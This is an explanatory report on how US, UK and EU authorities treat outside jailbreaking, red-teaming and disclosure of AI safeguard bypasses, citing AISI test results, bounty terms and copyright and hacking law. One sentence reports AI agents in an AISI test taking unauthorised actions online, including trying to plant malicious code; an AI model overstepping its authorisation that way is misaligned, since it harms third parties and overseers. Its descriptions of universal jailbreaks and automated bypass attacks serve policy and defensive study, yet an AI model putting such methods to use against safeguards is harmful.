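# Government positions on third-party AI red-teaming and vulnerability reporting

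## What did the White House ask of AI developers in 2023, and did it cover public jailbreaking?

Companies that release AI chatbots try to stop them from giving certain kinds of help, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. They train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. These measures are called safeguards, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past them. Some jailbreaks produce a single forbidden answer, while a universal jailbreak can produce a whole class of harmful behaviour with one technique. Red-teaming, a term AI companies took from computer security, means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws so that someone can fix them.

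Red-teamers who work for neither the developer nor a government are third parties, or outsiders. Some are invited. Others break a released model's safeguards without an invitation and publish the method or the output, which is called public jailbreaking. The best-known public jailbreaker uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator and posts jailbreaks of new models on social media.

For decades, the custom in software security has been that an uninvited researcher who finds a bug reports it privately to the vendor and publishes only after there has been time for a fix. This is called coordinated disclosure, and companies often encourage it with a bug bounty, which pays for reports made under set rules. Jailbreaks fit this custom badly. An ordinary bug can usually be removed by correcting particular lines of code, but a jailbreak exploits the way a model responds to language. The developer therefore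 has to retrain the model or add a filter that a reworded attempt may still get past.

How hard such problems are to fix is disputed. Google has described fixing them as "long-term, cross-disciplinary" work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, pointing to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. (Rich Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and works at the research non-profit MATS; Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that red-teams models for developers and governments.) They also note that one jailbreak can work on several companies' models, so telling only one company can leave the others exposed. The harm from a jailbreak depends on what the output lets someone do, since the same technique might produce a rude poem or a usable weapon design.

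A government can test AI models itself, make developers test them, make developers accept reports from outsiders, or decide whether to protect or punish those outsiders. Broadly speaking, the White House did a good deal about testing and reporting in 2023 but did not settle how the law treats someone who posts a jailbreak online.

### The July 2023 commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024. The original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, three of which relate to jailbreaks.

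In one commitment, companies promise to red-team new models, both internally and with "independent domain experts", for risks that include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. Each company chooses its own experts.

Another commitment deals with outsiders directly. The companies accept that weaknesses may remain after red-teaming, and they promise "bounty systems, contests, or prizes to incent the responsible disclosure of weaknesses". The example given of a weakness is "unsafe behaviors", which on any ordinary reading includes jailbreaks. But the same sentence lets a company include AI systems in its existing bug bounty instead, and that part doesn't mention unsafe behaviour. A company could add its chatbot to an existing bounty, pay for flaws that leak other users' data, reject every jailbreak report, and still fairly claim to have kept its promise.

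The companies also agree to work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about "attempts to circumvent safeguards", which the White House listed as an example of "emerging risks and threats". So the same person using the same prompt could be welcomed for finding a weakness under the reporting commitment and reported to competitors as a threat under the information-sharing one. Presumably the difference depends on whether they went to the company first, though the text doesn't specify this.

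The White House did not define "responsible disclosure", which in security usually means much the same as coordinated disclosure. On that reading, the commitment rewards people who hold back from publishing, but it sets no date after which they may publish and does not assure them that the company will reply. The companies also do not promise to refrain from suing or banning people who test without an invitation. A bounty open only to people the company has picked would satisfy the wording. The commitments neither help people who post a jailbreak on the day a model comes out nor forbid them to do so, since only companies signed them.

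The July commitments did not cover the models that people were jailbreaking that summer. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models a new one would have to surpass. The White House's September version, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead uses the signing company's own most advanced model as the benchmark. Without that change, a company well behind the frontier would have promised very little. The September text also adds caveats about privacy law and contractual obligations to the passages on red-teaming and information sharing, but it leaves the wording of the reporting clause unchanged.

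The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), simplified the commitments for the public. It described "a robust reporting mechanism" through which people could find problems and companies could fix them quickly, but the commitments set no deadline for fixes.

The commitments also had no designated enforcer. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported for the Associated Press on the day of the announcement that there were no details of who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could enforce them because it can treat a broken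 public promise as a deceptive practice. That would be a slow and indirect way to make a company open a bounty scheme.

### A crowd attacks the chatbots at DEF CON

Three weeks after the announcement, the White House backed an event that looked much more like public jailbreaking. At DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, the AI Village and partners including Humane Intelligence and SeedAI let thousands of people try to break the leading companies' chatbots. Alan Mislove, who worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that the office's staff gave the organisers technical help with the design. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, White House involvement was needed to persuade the companies to take part.

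The organisers supplied laptops and timed access, as the AI Village (2023) had announced, and participants scored points for each of 21 challenges they completed. Participants did not know whose model they were attacking. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages exchanged with the models over two and a half days. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and the judges accepted 2,702, or about 42 percent.

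Those figures show less about jailbreaks than they seem to. Many of the challenges involved getting a model to make a mistake, such as doing arithmetic wrongly or inventing an ocean. Others tested whether a model would break its rules, for instance by giving instructions for secretly watching someone or revealing a hidden credit card number. The credit card challenge was the most popular, with 2,350 conversations. No challenge was about weapons. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates of 76 percent for faulty mathematics and 61 percent for false geography, and reports that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into violating their own guidelines. That finding is limited evidence of what a determined expert could do, because participants had less than an hour per session and the safeguards were those of 2023.

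The organisers' later report better explains why jailbreaks are hard to police. According to its summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting. If so, a filter that looks for hostile users will miss many of them and catch some innocent ones. Judging was also difficult. CyberScoop described a participant who got a model to rank doctors above other professions, in a challenge about treating some groups of people as less valuable. The expert judges could not agree on whether the model had failed.

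Mislove wrote that outside red-teaming "can be an effective tool to identify novel AI risks" and hoped for more such events. This was the strongest White House endorsement of crowds attacking models in this period, and it applied to a crowd that the companies had agreed to let in. The companies would get the data to improve their models, and approved researchers might get it later. Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village, told CyberScoop, "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like." The dataset that the organisers eventually released did not label which company's model had produced each answer.

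A second event, in August 2024, came closer to what the reporting commitment describes. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers tested one open model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. They filed reports with a panel that included people from OLMo's safety programme, and the panel paid bounties for reports showing that the model's documentation needed to change. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, contrasts this with the search for one-off prompts the year before. The 2024 organisers cared more about how an outsider reports a flaw and how a developer decides whether the report describes a real one.

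### Executive Order 14110

In October 2023, President Biden moved from making requests of AI developers to imposing requirements on them. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system ...". The flaws can include harmful outputs and risks of misuse. The word "often" leaves room for people who work without the developer, but one person posting screenshots of a jailbreak would probably not count as a structured testing effort. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that this definition is broader than the usual security one, which centres on imitating an attacker, and that legal protections might have to change too.

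The order's main demand applied to companies building "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could, for example, carry out powerful cyberattacks or make it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require these companies to report the results of red-team tests to the government, along with what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for such tests and help set up places to run them. Until the guidelines existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

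Commerce was also to define which models the duty covered. Until it did, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This kind of threshold is easy to check but doesn't measure how well a model's safeguards hold. The order's definition of a dual-use model included models whose developers had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses. The drafters therefore did not treat safeguards as proof that a capability was out of reach, which is much the same argument that people who jailbreak models in public make.

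Still, the order gave those people no part in the reporting system. Companies reported their results to the government, and the interim rule covered testing "that the company has conducted". If an outsider posted a jailbreak of a covered model, the company had no clear duty to tell anyone.

The arrangement lasted under fifteen months. President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

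### What the 2025 AI Action Plan offered instead

The Trump administration's replacement for the revoked order, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, came out in July 2025. It describes the order as the beginning of "an onerous regulatory regime" and does not require developers to test their models or report the results. Its recommendations are for federal agencies. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers.

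The plan provides for outside testers only through a proposed "AI hackathon initiative", in which several departments would invite "the best and brightest from U.S. academia" to test AI systems for security vulnerabilities and "use control", among other things. "Use control" may well cover safeguards against misuse, but the plan doesn't explain the term. As at DEF CON, testing would be by invitation, and the testers would come from universities, where many public jailbreakers don't work.

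The plan's reporting measures mostly concern information the government passes on. It recommends a new centre to share information about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure, and channels for federal agencies to tell companies about vulnerabilities they know of. It also has agencies encourage "the responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information", which seems similar to the 2023 commitment but without the bounties. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the subject of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, kept participation voluntary. None of these measures gives outsiders a place to report a jailbreak, so the 2023 promise about bounties still matters.

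### Did the companies keep their word?

Trump's revocation did not undo the voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a team from Brown, Harvard and Stanford (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent overall and 34.4 percent for third-party reporting. On third-party reporting, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got full marks, five companies got half, and the other eight (Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) got zero.

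The 34.4 percent score is probably too low. Wang and colleagues used one indicator for setting up a bounty, contest or prize and another for adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty. But the White House joined these with an "or", so on the literal wording either was enough, and the five companies with half marks (Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta) did what they had promised. By that reading, there is public evidence that eight of the 16 companies kept the commitment.

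For those eight, the lack of evidence doesn't quite prove a broken promise, because the scoring relied on companies' own publications. But a secret bounty would be odd, as Wang and colleagues also note. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty, but the researchers gave it none because the company had not specified that the bounty covered its AI systems.

The scores are too generous as a measure of jailbreak coverage, because a company could earn its mark by including AI products in a bounty that excluded jailbreaks. Google and Meta both earned the mark for including AI systems, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in August 2026, list Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose vulnerability programmes explicitly exclude jailbreaks. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting one. The table shows the position they described; "CBRN" stands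 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "NDA" for non-disclosure agreement.

| Developer | Where a jailbreak report can go | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bug bounty for CBRN jailbreaks | Applicants need acceptance and must sign an NDA, which covers prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
| Anthropic | Bug bounty for CBRN jailbreaks | Applicants need acceptance and must sign an NDA, which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
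| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreak channel for its Claude Fable 5 model | Anyone may report, without an NDA or pay; they may publish once they have coordinated the timing, and may tell other affected developers |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback button and legal complaint form inside the product | No way to describe the method and no guarantee of action |
| Meta | No route through its vulnerability programme | None |
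| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address, outside the bounty | No guarantee of a reply |

Barton-Cooper tried the last of these in October 2025, when he emailed the company, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. This is one report to one company, but a report about a danger this serious deserved an answer.

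Barton-Cooper and Gleave would both benefit from more open channels, since Barton-Cooper submits jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation makes its living testing models. But the terms they quote are the companies' own, and they concede the best argument for NDAs, which is that a jailbreak published before a fix can help someone do serious harm. They object to the NDAs' length and scope. Under the CBRN bounties, a researcher may not publish without the company's consent even after a fix, and has no clear right to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. The companies also grade the reports themselves, often against unpublished criteria (shared severity scales began to appear only in 2026).

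A researcher who finds a CBRN jailbreak and won't accept those terms, or doesn't get into the programme, has no safe official way to report it to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't recommend posting a powerful jailbreak openly, because criminals could use it before the developer fixes it, but they report that many jailbreakers publish on X anyway. Anthropic's cyber channel is much closer to the coordinated disclosure that security researchers are used to. Anthropic opened it three years after promising the White House that it would reward people who report weaknesses, and only after the US government had reacted to a jailbreak of Fable 5.

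## What has the UK government found about jailbreaks, and what does it want outsiders to do with them?

While the White House was asking companies to test their own models, the UK government hired a red team to test the leading companies' safeguards. The team is part of its AI Security Institute (AISI), which was founded in 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The team's results are the best public evidence on how well those safeguards work.

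### The May 2024 results

AISI published its first results on 20 May 2024. It had tested five large language models already in public use, which it identified only by colour. It reported that "all tested LLMs" were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but its jailbreak results cover only four of the five.

The testers used two sets of harmful questions. One came from HarmBench, a public benchmark. AISI wrote the other privately, choosing questions that people would rarely need answered for a harmless purpose. The testers asked each question plainly, then again with a fairly simple attack. They used one attack per model, tuning it on a few questions before trying it on new ones. An automated grader, with some help from human experts, judged whether the model had complied. AISI counted compliance both on the first attempt and on the best of five.

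Without an attack, most models rarely complied, although one did so on up to 28 percent of the private questions. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that with an attack, every model complied at least once in five attempts on 90 to 100 percent of questions. The rate for a single attempt could be lower, but that would hardly matter to an attacker, who can easily try five times.

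A model can comply with a harmful request without giving an attacker real help. To test whether the attacks made the models' answers less accurate, AISI asked harmless questions on similar subjects, with and without the attack, and found no substantial drop in accuracy. AISI had no answer key for the harmful questions, so it could only infer that those answers might be correct too.

A model that complies with every request is still limited by its abilities. In the same round of tests, most of the models did about as well as PhD-level experts on more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, but they struggled with hacking challenges meant for university students. A jailbroken model in early 2024 might therefore have agreed to help with a cyberattack but performed poorly.

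That reassurance had weakened by December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A jailbreak that was mostly embarrassing in 2024 could be dangerous on a newer model. AISI had by then tested a model that could complete some cyber tasks that usually require a human with ten years' experience. It had also found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus in the lab, compared with people who had only the internet.

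### Harder to break, but still breakable

By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems and found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. This finding is stronger than the 2024 result, which mostly measured whether models refused.

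Yet AISI also reported a lot of progress. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older model and more than 7 hours for the newer one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

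That figure comes from one pair of models in one of the best-defended areas. The two tests also differed, because the expert used an already public attack on the older model but had to invent one for the newer model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI red team's work, Xander Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and gave other comparisons that show how uneven the progress has been.

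| What varied | Quicker to jailbreak | Slower to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (six months apart, biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Type of request (same model) | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Developer (recent models) | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

So a safeguard can improve enormously and still fail. Independent laboratories rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes they withstand experts with tools, and nobody expects them to hold out forever. A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to break would deter most people who are just curious, but not necessarily a determined group. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

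The improvement came mostly from companies' spending on defences. AISI found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Companies have concentrated on biological misuse. This explains why, as Davies described, a developer can report strong safeguards for a new model and people on Twitter (now X) can still quickly post toxic output from it. The posts often involve requests that the company defended against less heavily.

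Progress has been much slower for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate filter, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

These findings make publishing a jailbreak more consequential, because the harder one is to find, the more work publication saves an attacker. Someone who copies a working method from social media skips the seven hours, much as AISI's expert broke the older model in ten minutes using an attack that others had made public. But publication also alerts the developer, and AISI credits some of the recent progress to companies finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly.

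### Newer tests in 2026

In February 2026 AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated way of finding universal jailbreaks. AISI used it against two of the strongest defences then in use: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for dangerous exchanges, and the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. Human red-teamers had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system, with only one fully successful attack.

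The testers scored answers to biological misuse questions by whether they contained specific technical details. Against Anthropic's system, the average score rose from 0 to 25.5 percent, and to 68 percent when the testers added basic prompting. Against OpenAI's filter, it reached 75.6 percent. The attacks cost about $330 to run against Anthropic's system and about $210 against OpenAI's.

The attack was harder than those prices suggest. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The work against OpenAI's filter also took hundreds of thousands of queries, on accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans. An ordinary account would probably have been banned long before the attack succeeded.

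AISI told both companies before it published, and both developed countermeasures. It then described the general approach in public but withheld some details, the attack prompts and the code. This coordinated disclosure by a government body shows that a jailbreaker can tell the public about a serious weakness without handing over a working attack.

AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026. According to the security vendor Penligent, which summarised OpenAI's safety documentation, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing up to launch. It developed some within hours, though with extensive inside access that ordinary users don't have.

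FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave heads, got a different result that month. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported that an attacker could jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol (one version of GPT-5.6) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 resisted FAR.AI's attempts. A model that resists jailbreaks in one test can fail in another, so such a result means little unless readers know the tester's budget and access.

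OpenAI has since reported further gains. Its *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5 percent for the newer Astra model on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company's score on its own tests is weaker evidence than an outside attack, but like AISI's timings, it suggests that safeguards are improving.

The outlook for open-weight models is less encouraging. In October 2026 AISI published a test of open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked, but further training might undo its effect.

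### What the UK wants outsiders to do

The UK's early policy on outside reports drew heavily on the White House's. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out nine safety processes for companies, six of which many leading developers had already promised the White House in July 2023. In May 2024 the UK and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies agreed to give third parties incentives to find and report issues and vulnerabilities, in nearly the same words as the White House commitments.

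The Seoul clause was also voluntary and set no deadline for replying to a report. But it covered companies that hadn't signed in Washington, including xAI. Seventeen months later, xAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report.

The most detailed UK advice is AISI's September 2025 article *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency. In it, Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of AISI consider how far methods for handling software bugs could work for jailbreaks, which they call safeguard bypasses. They start from the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, guidance for ordinary software that recommends a dedicated email address or web form so that reports reach someone who can help fix the problem.

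Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* names two kinds of programme. A Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme pays for reports, like any bug bounty, while a Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme gives people a way to send them in. The second would suit a researcher who doesn't want money or won't accept a bounty's terms.

Kate S and Kirk hoped such programmes would keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage responsible disclosure. But they said a company should first have mature security and a working process for handling reports, because otherwise it might mishandle the jailbreaks people send. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, it should also define clearly what counts as a success, and deal with the weaknesses it can find on its own before inviting anyone else. Reports should be easy to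 track and reproduce, though jailbreaks are harder to reproduce than most bugs because a model can refuse a prompt that it answered a minute earlier.

They admitted that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left several questions open:

- what incentives participants need
- how developers should fix the weaknesses that people report
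- how companies should work together on a jailbreak that affects several models
- how to judge a jailbreak's severity without knowing where the model will be used
- how public and open the programmes should be

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale, but the question about openness matters most for public jailbreakers.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the two agencies welcomed programmes through which members of the public can report jailbreaks to developers. They did not endorse publishing jailbreaks, and they hadn't decided how public the reporting programmes should be, so the magazine's headline, that the NCSC "supports public disclosure", is misleading. Uninvited testers also gained no legal protection, because an article can't change the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's main law against hacking.

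Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University whose comments Rowe published alongside the advice, warned that AI can quickly turn a published demonstration of a software flaw into a usable weapon, leaving defenders less time to respond. Curran was talking about ordinary software, but a published jailbreak prompt needs even less work, since anyone can paste it into a chatbot.

The UK has supported outside attackers when they work within set rules. AISI helped run and judge a public competition with the security company Gray Swan in which people attacked AI agents. The NCSC and AISI drew on that experience for their advice. AISI also opened a bounty in November 2024, for new tests of dangerous capabilities rather than for jailbreaks.

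### Do outsiders find anything new?

AISI's record could suggest that public jailbreakers mostly repeat what officials already know. If AISI has broken every model it has tested, a post showing that the latest one can be broken reveals little new. Government testers also have access and tools that few people posting on X could match. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with giving the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers used an automated system to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which the company then used to improve its defences.

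But testers can know that a model is breakable without knowing every way to break it. AISI's ten-minute attack came from public knowledge, so outsiders had found something useful to official testers. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that users might interact with models in ways it hadn't anticipated. Kate S and Kirk recommended outside reports after release, which suggests they didn't think testing before release caught everything.

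Official testing also has gaps that outsiders can fill. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August 2026 that the UK did not require testing before release. The government told Parliament that AISI gets early access to the main models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, but that access depends on the companies' goodwill. The next month, Anthropic withheld a new model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company had earlier paused some outside cyber tests after AI agents in an AISI test took unauthorised actions on the internet, including trying to plant malicious code in a real project.

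AISI also didn't name the models in its 2024 results or its 2025 timings, so customers couldn't use either to avoid the weakest models. Someone who publicly jailbreaks a named model shows customers that the model is vulnerable.

The evidence suggests that outsiders help, mainly by finding particular weaknesses and testing models that officials can't access. How much they help is unclear, because neither AISI nor the companies have published how many outside reports described jailbreaks they already knew about. Most of this benefit doesn't require publishing a working method, since a private report can get a weakness fixed and a public result without the prompt can warn customers. The case for publishing more is strongest when a developer ignores reports, although doing so could then leave a dangerous jailbreak in circulation with nobody working on a fix.

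## What does the law require of developers, and does it protect outsiders who jailbreak models?

The White House commitments and the UK's advice were voluntary. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most powerful models to test them by attacking them and to document the results. But it regulates companies, as Biden's executive order did, and does little for people who test models without an invitation. In the United States, those people have had to work out how two older laws, one on copyright and one on hacking, apply to prompting a chatbot.

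### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission that its model meets the threshold, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example because so many businesses use it.

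Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (in practice, red-teaming) to find and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A developer that learned of a jailbreak posted on X would have to assess and reduce the risk, but would not have to report a serious incident unless the jailbreak had led to one of these harms.

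These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though the Commission gained the power to fine developers only on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, included a delay to the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not to the Article 55 duties.

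### The Code of Practice and its safe harbour

Article 55 leaves developers free to do all their red-teaming in-house. The expectation that they will bring in outsiders comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that deals with red-teaming, and Meta refused to sign.

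Under that chapter, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model, in addition to its own testers. It can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one whose risks have already proved acceptable, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception is probably more important, because the company makes the comparison itself.

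The chapter also provides for outside testing after release, and for this testing it includes a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith researchers. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless it is similarly safe. They promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is much more generous to researchers than the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for CBRN jailbreaks, which don't limit the delay.

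However, the promise covers only evaluators the company has accepted, so it doesn't extend to someone who jailbreaks a model through an ordinary account and posts the result without applying. The chapter mentions bug bounties as one way to monitor a released model, but companies don't have to offer them. Neither the Act nor the Code gives an uninvited jailbreaker a right to test or a defence if the developer sues.

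### Is a safeguard a digital lock?

In the United States, researchers worried that jailbreaking might be illegal under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. This 1998 law bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software can be copyrighted too, so a chatbot's safeguards might conceivably count as a lock.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the ban on circumventing copyright protection systems, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Security researchers already had an exemption, but according to the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), it applies only if they lawfully acquired the machine that runs the program or have its operator's permission. Someone who tests ChatGPT without permission meets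 neither condition, because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls.

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" research more broadly, including tests for discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. They cited an open letter in which more than 350 people, led by MIT researchers, argued that the risk of account suspensions and legal reprisals was discouraging independent testing. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), a security industry group, argued in a joint letter with academic researchers that so many signatures showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect".

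The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also wrote to stress the value of such research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the request in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024). NTIA's draft dropped the requirement for the operator's permission because most of the research was unauthorised.

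Opponents, including film, music and software industry groups, warned that the exemption could extend to Blu-ray players containing AI. They also argued that researchers' real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which a copyright exemption couldn't change.

The Register largely accepted the second argument and recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian refused it in October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) explains that the harm came from companies' control of their own platforms, since a company could suspend a researcher's account with or without an exemption. The exemption's supporters had submitted a paper making this point.

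In one of their examples, Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen from its image generator after he published evidence that it reproduced copyrighted images. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. The Office found no evidence that the company had ever threatened a section 1201 claim.

The Register also concluded that section 1201 probably doesn't apply to this kind of research. A digital lock, in the legal sense, normally requires the user to supply something, such as a password, to get access to a work. Hacking a login system could therefore break the law, but opening a new account after a ban would not, because the researcher logs in with valid details. A rate limit, which caps how quickly someone can send prompts, only requires users to slow down. The Office also noted that a "near infinite variety of prompts"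 gets through safeguards without any key, and that the system seems to process a jailbreak prompt like any other.

NTIA agreed with the Office about accounts and rate limits but thought that some jailbreaks probably did bypass an access control. Its example was a jailbreak that reveals a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions written by the company that runs it. This is the hardest case for the Office's view, because the safeguard protects a specific text that may be under copyright. It is also realistic, since public jailbreakers often post system prompts.

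### Why supporters called it a partial win

Supporters had asked the Office to say plainly if it thought section 1201 didn't apply, and the Office said so. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra wrote in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* that researchers threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit could now argue that the threat was baseless. Geiger had argued for the exemption at the hearing and had reason to look for good news, but this reading follows from the Office's own words. The Office even worried that granting an exemption would suggest that similar research not covered by the exemption was illegal.

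An exemption would still have been safer, because the Office based its view on the evidence it had received and a court could disagree. Geiger and Chopra also noted that breaking encryption to study an AI system for non-security reasons probably remains illegal. The Office did not endorse the methods it had placed outside section 1201. It wrote "This is not an approval of this conduct" about opening new accounts to get around a ban.

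### Does the hacking policy cover tests for bias?

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or, in some cases, to go beyond the access one has. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers. Its policy, also titled *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, defines good-faith research as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the findings mainly to improve security or safety, and looking for flaws in order to extort a company doesn't qualify.

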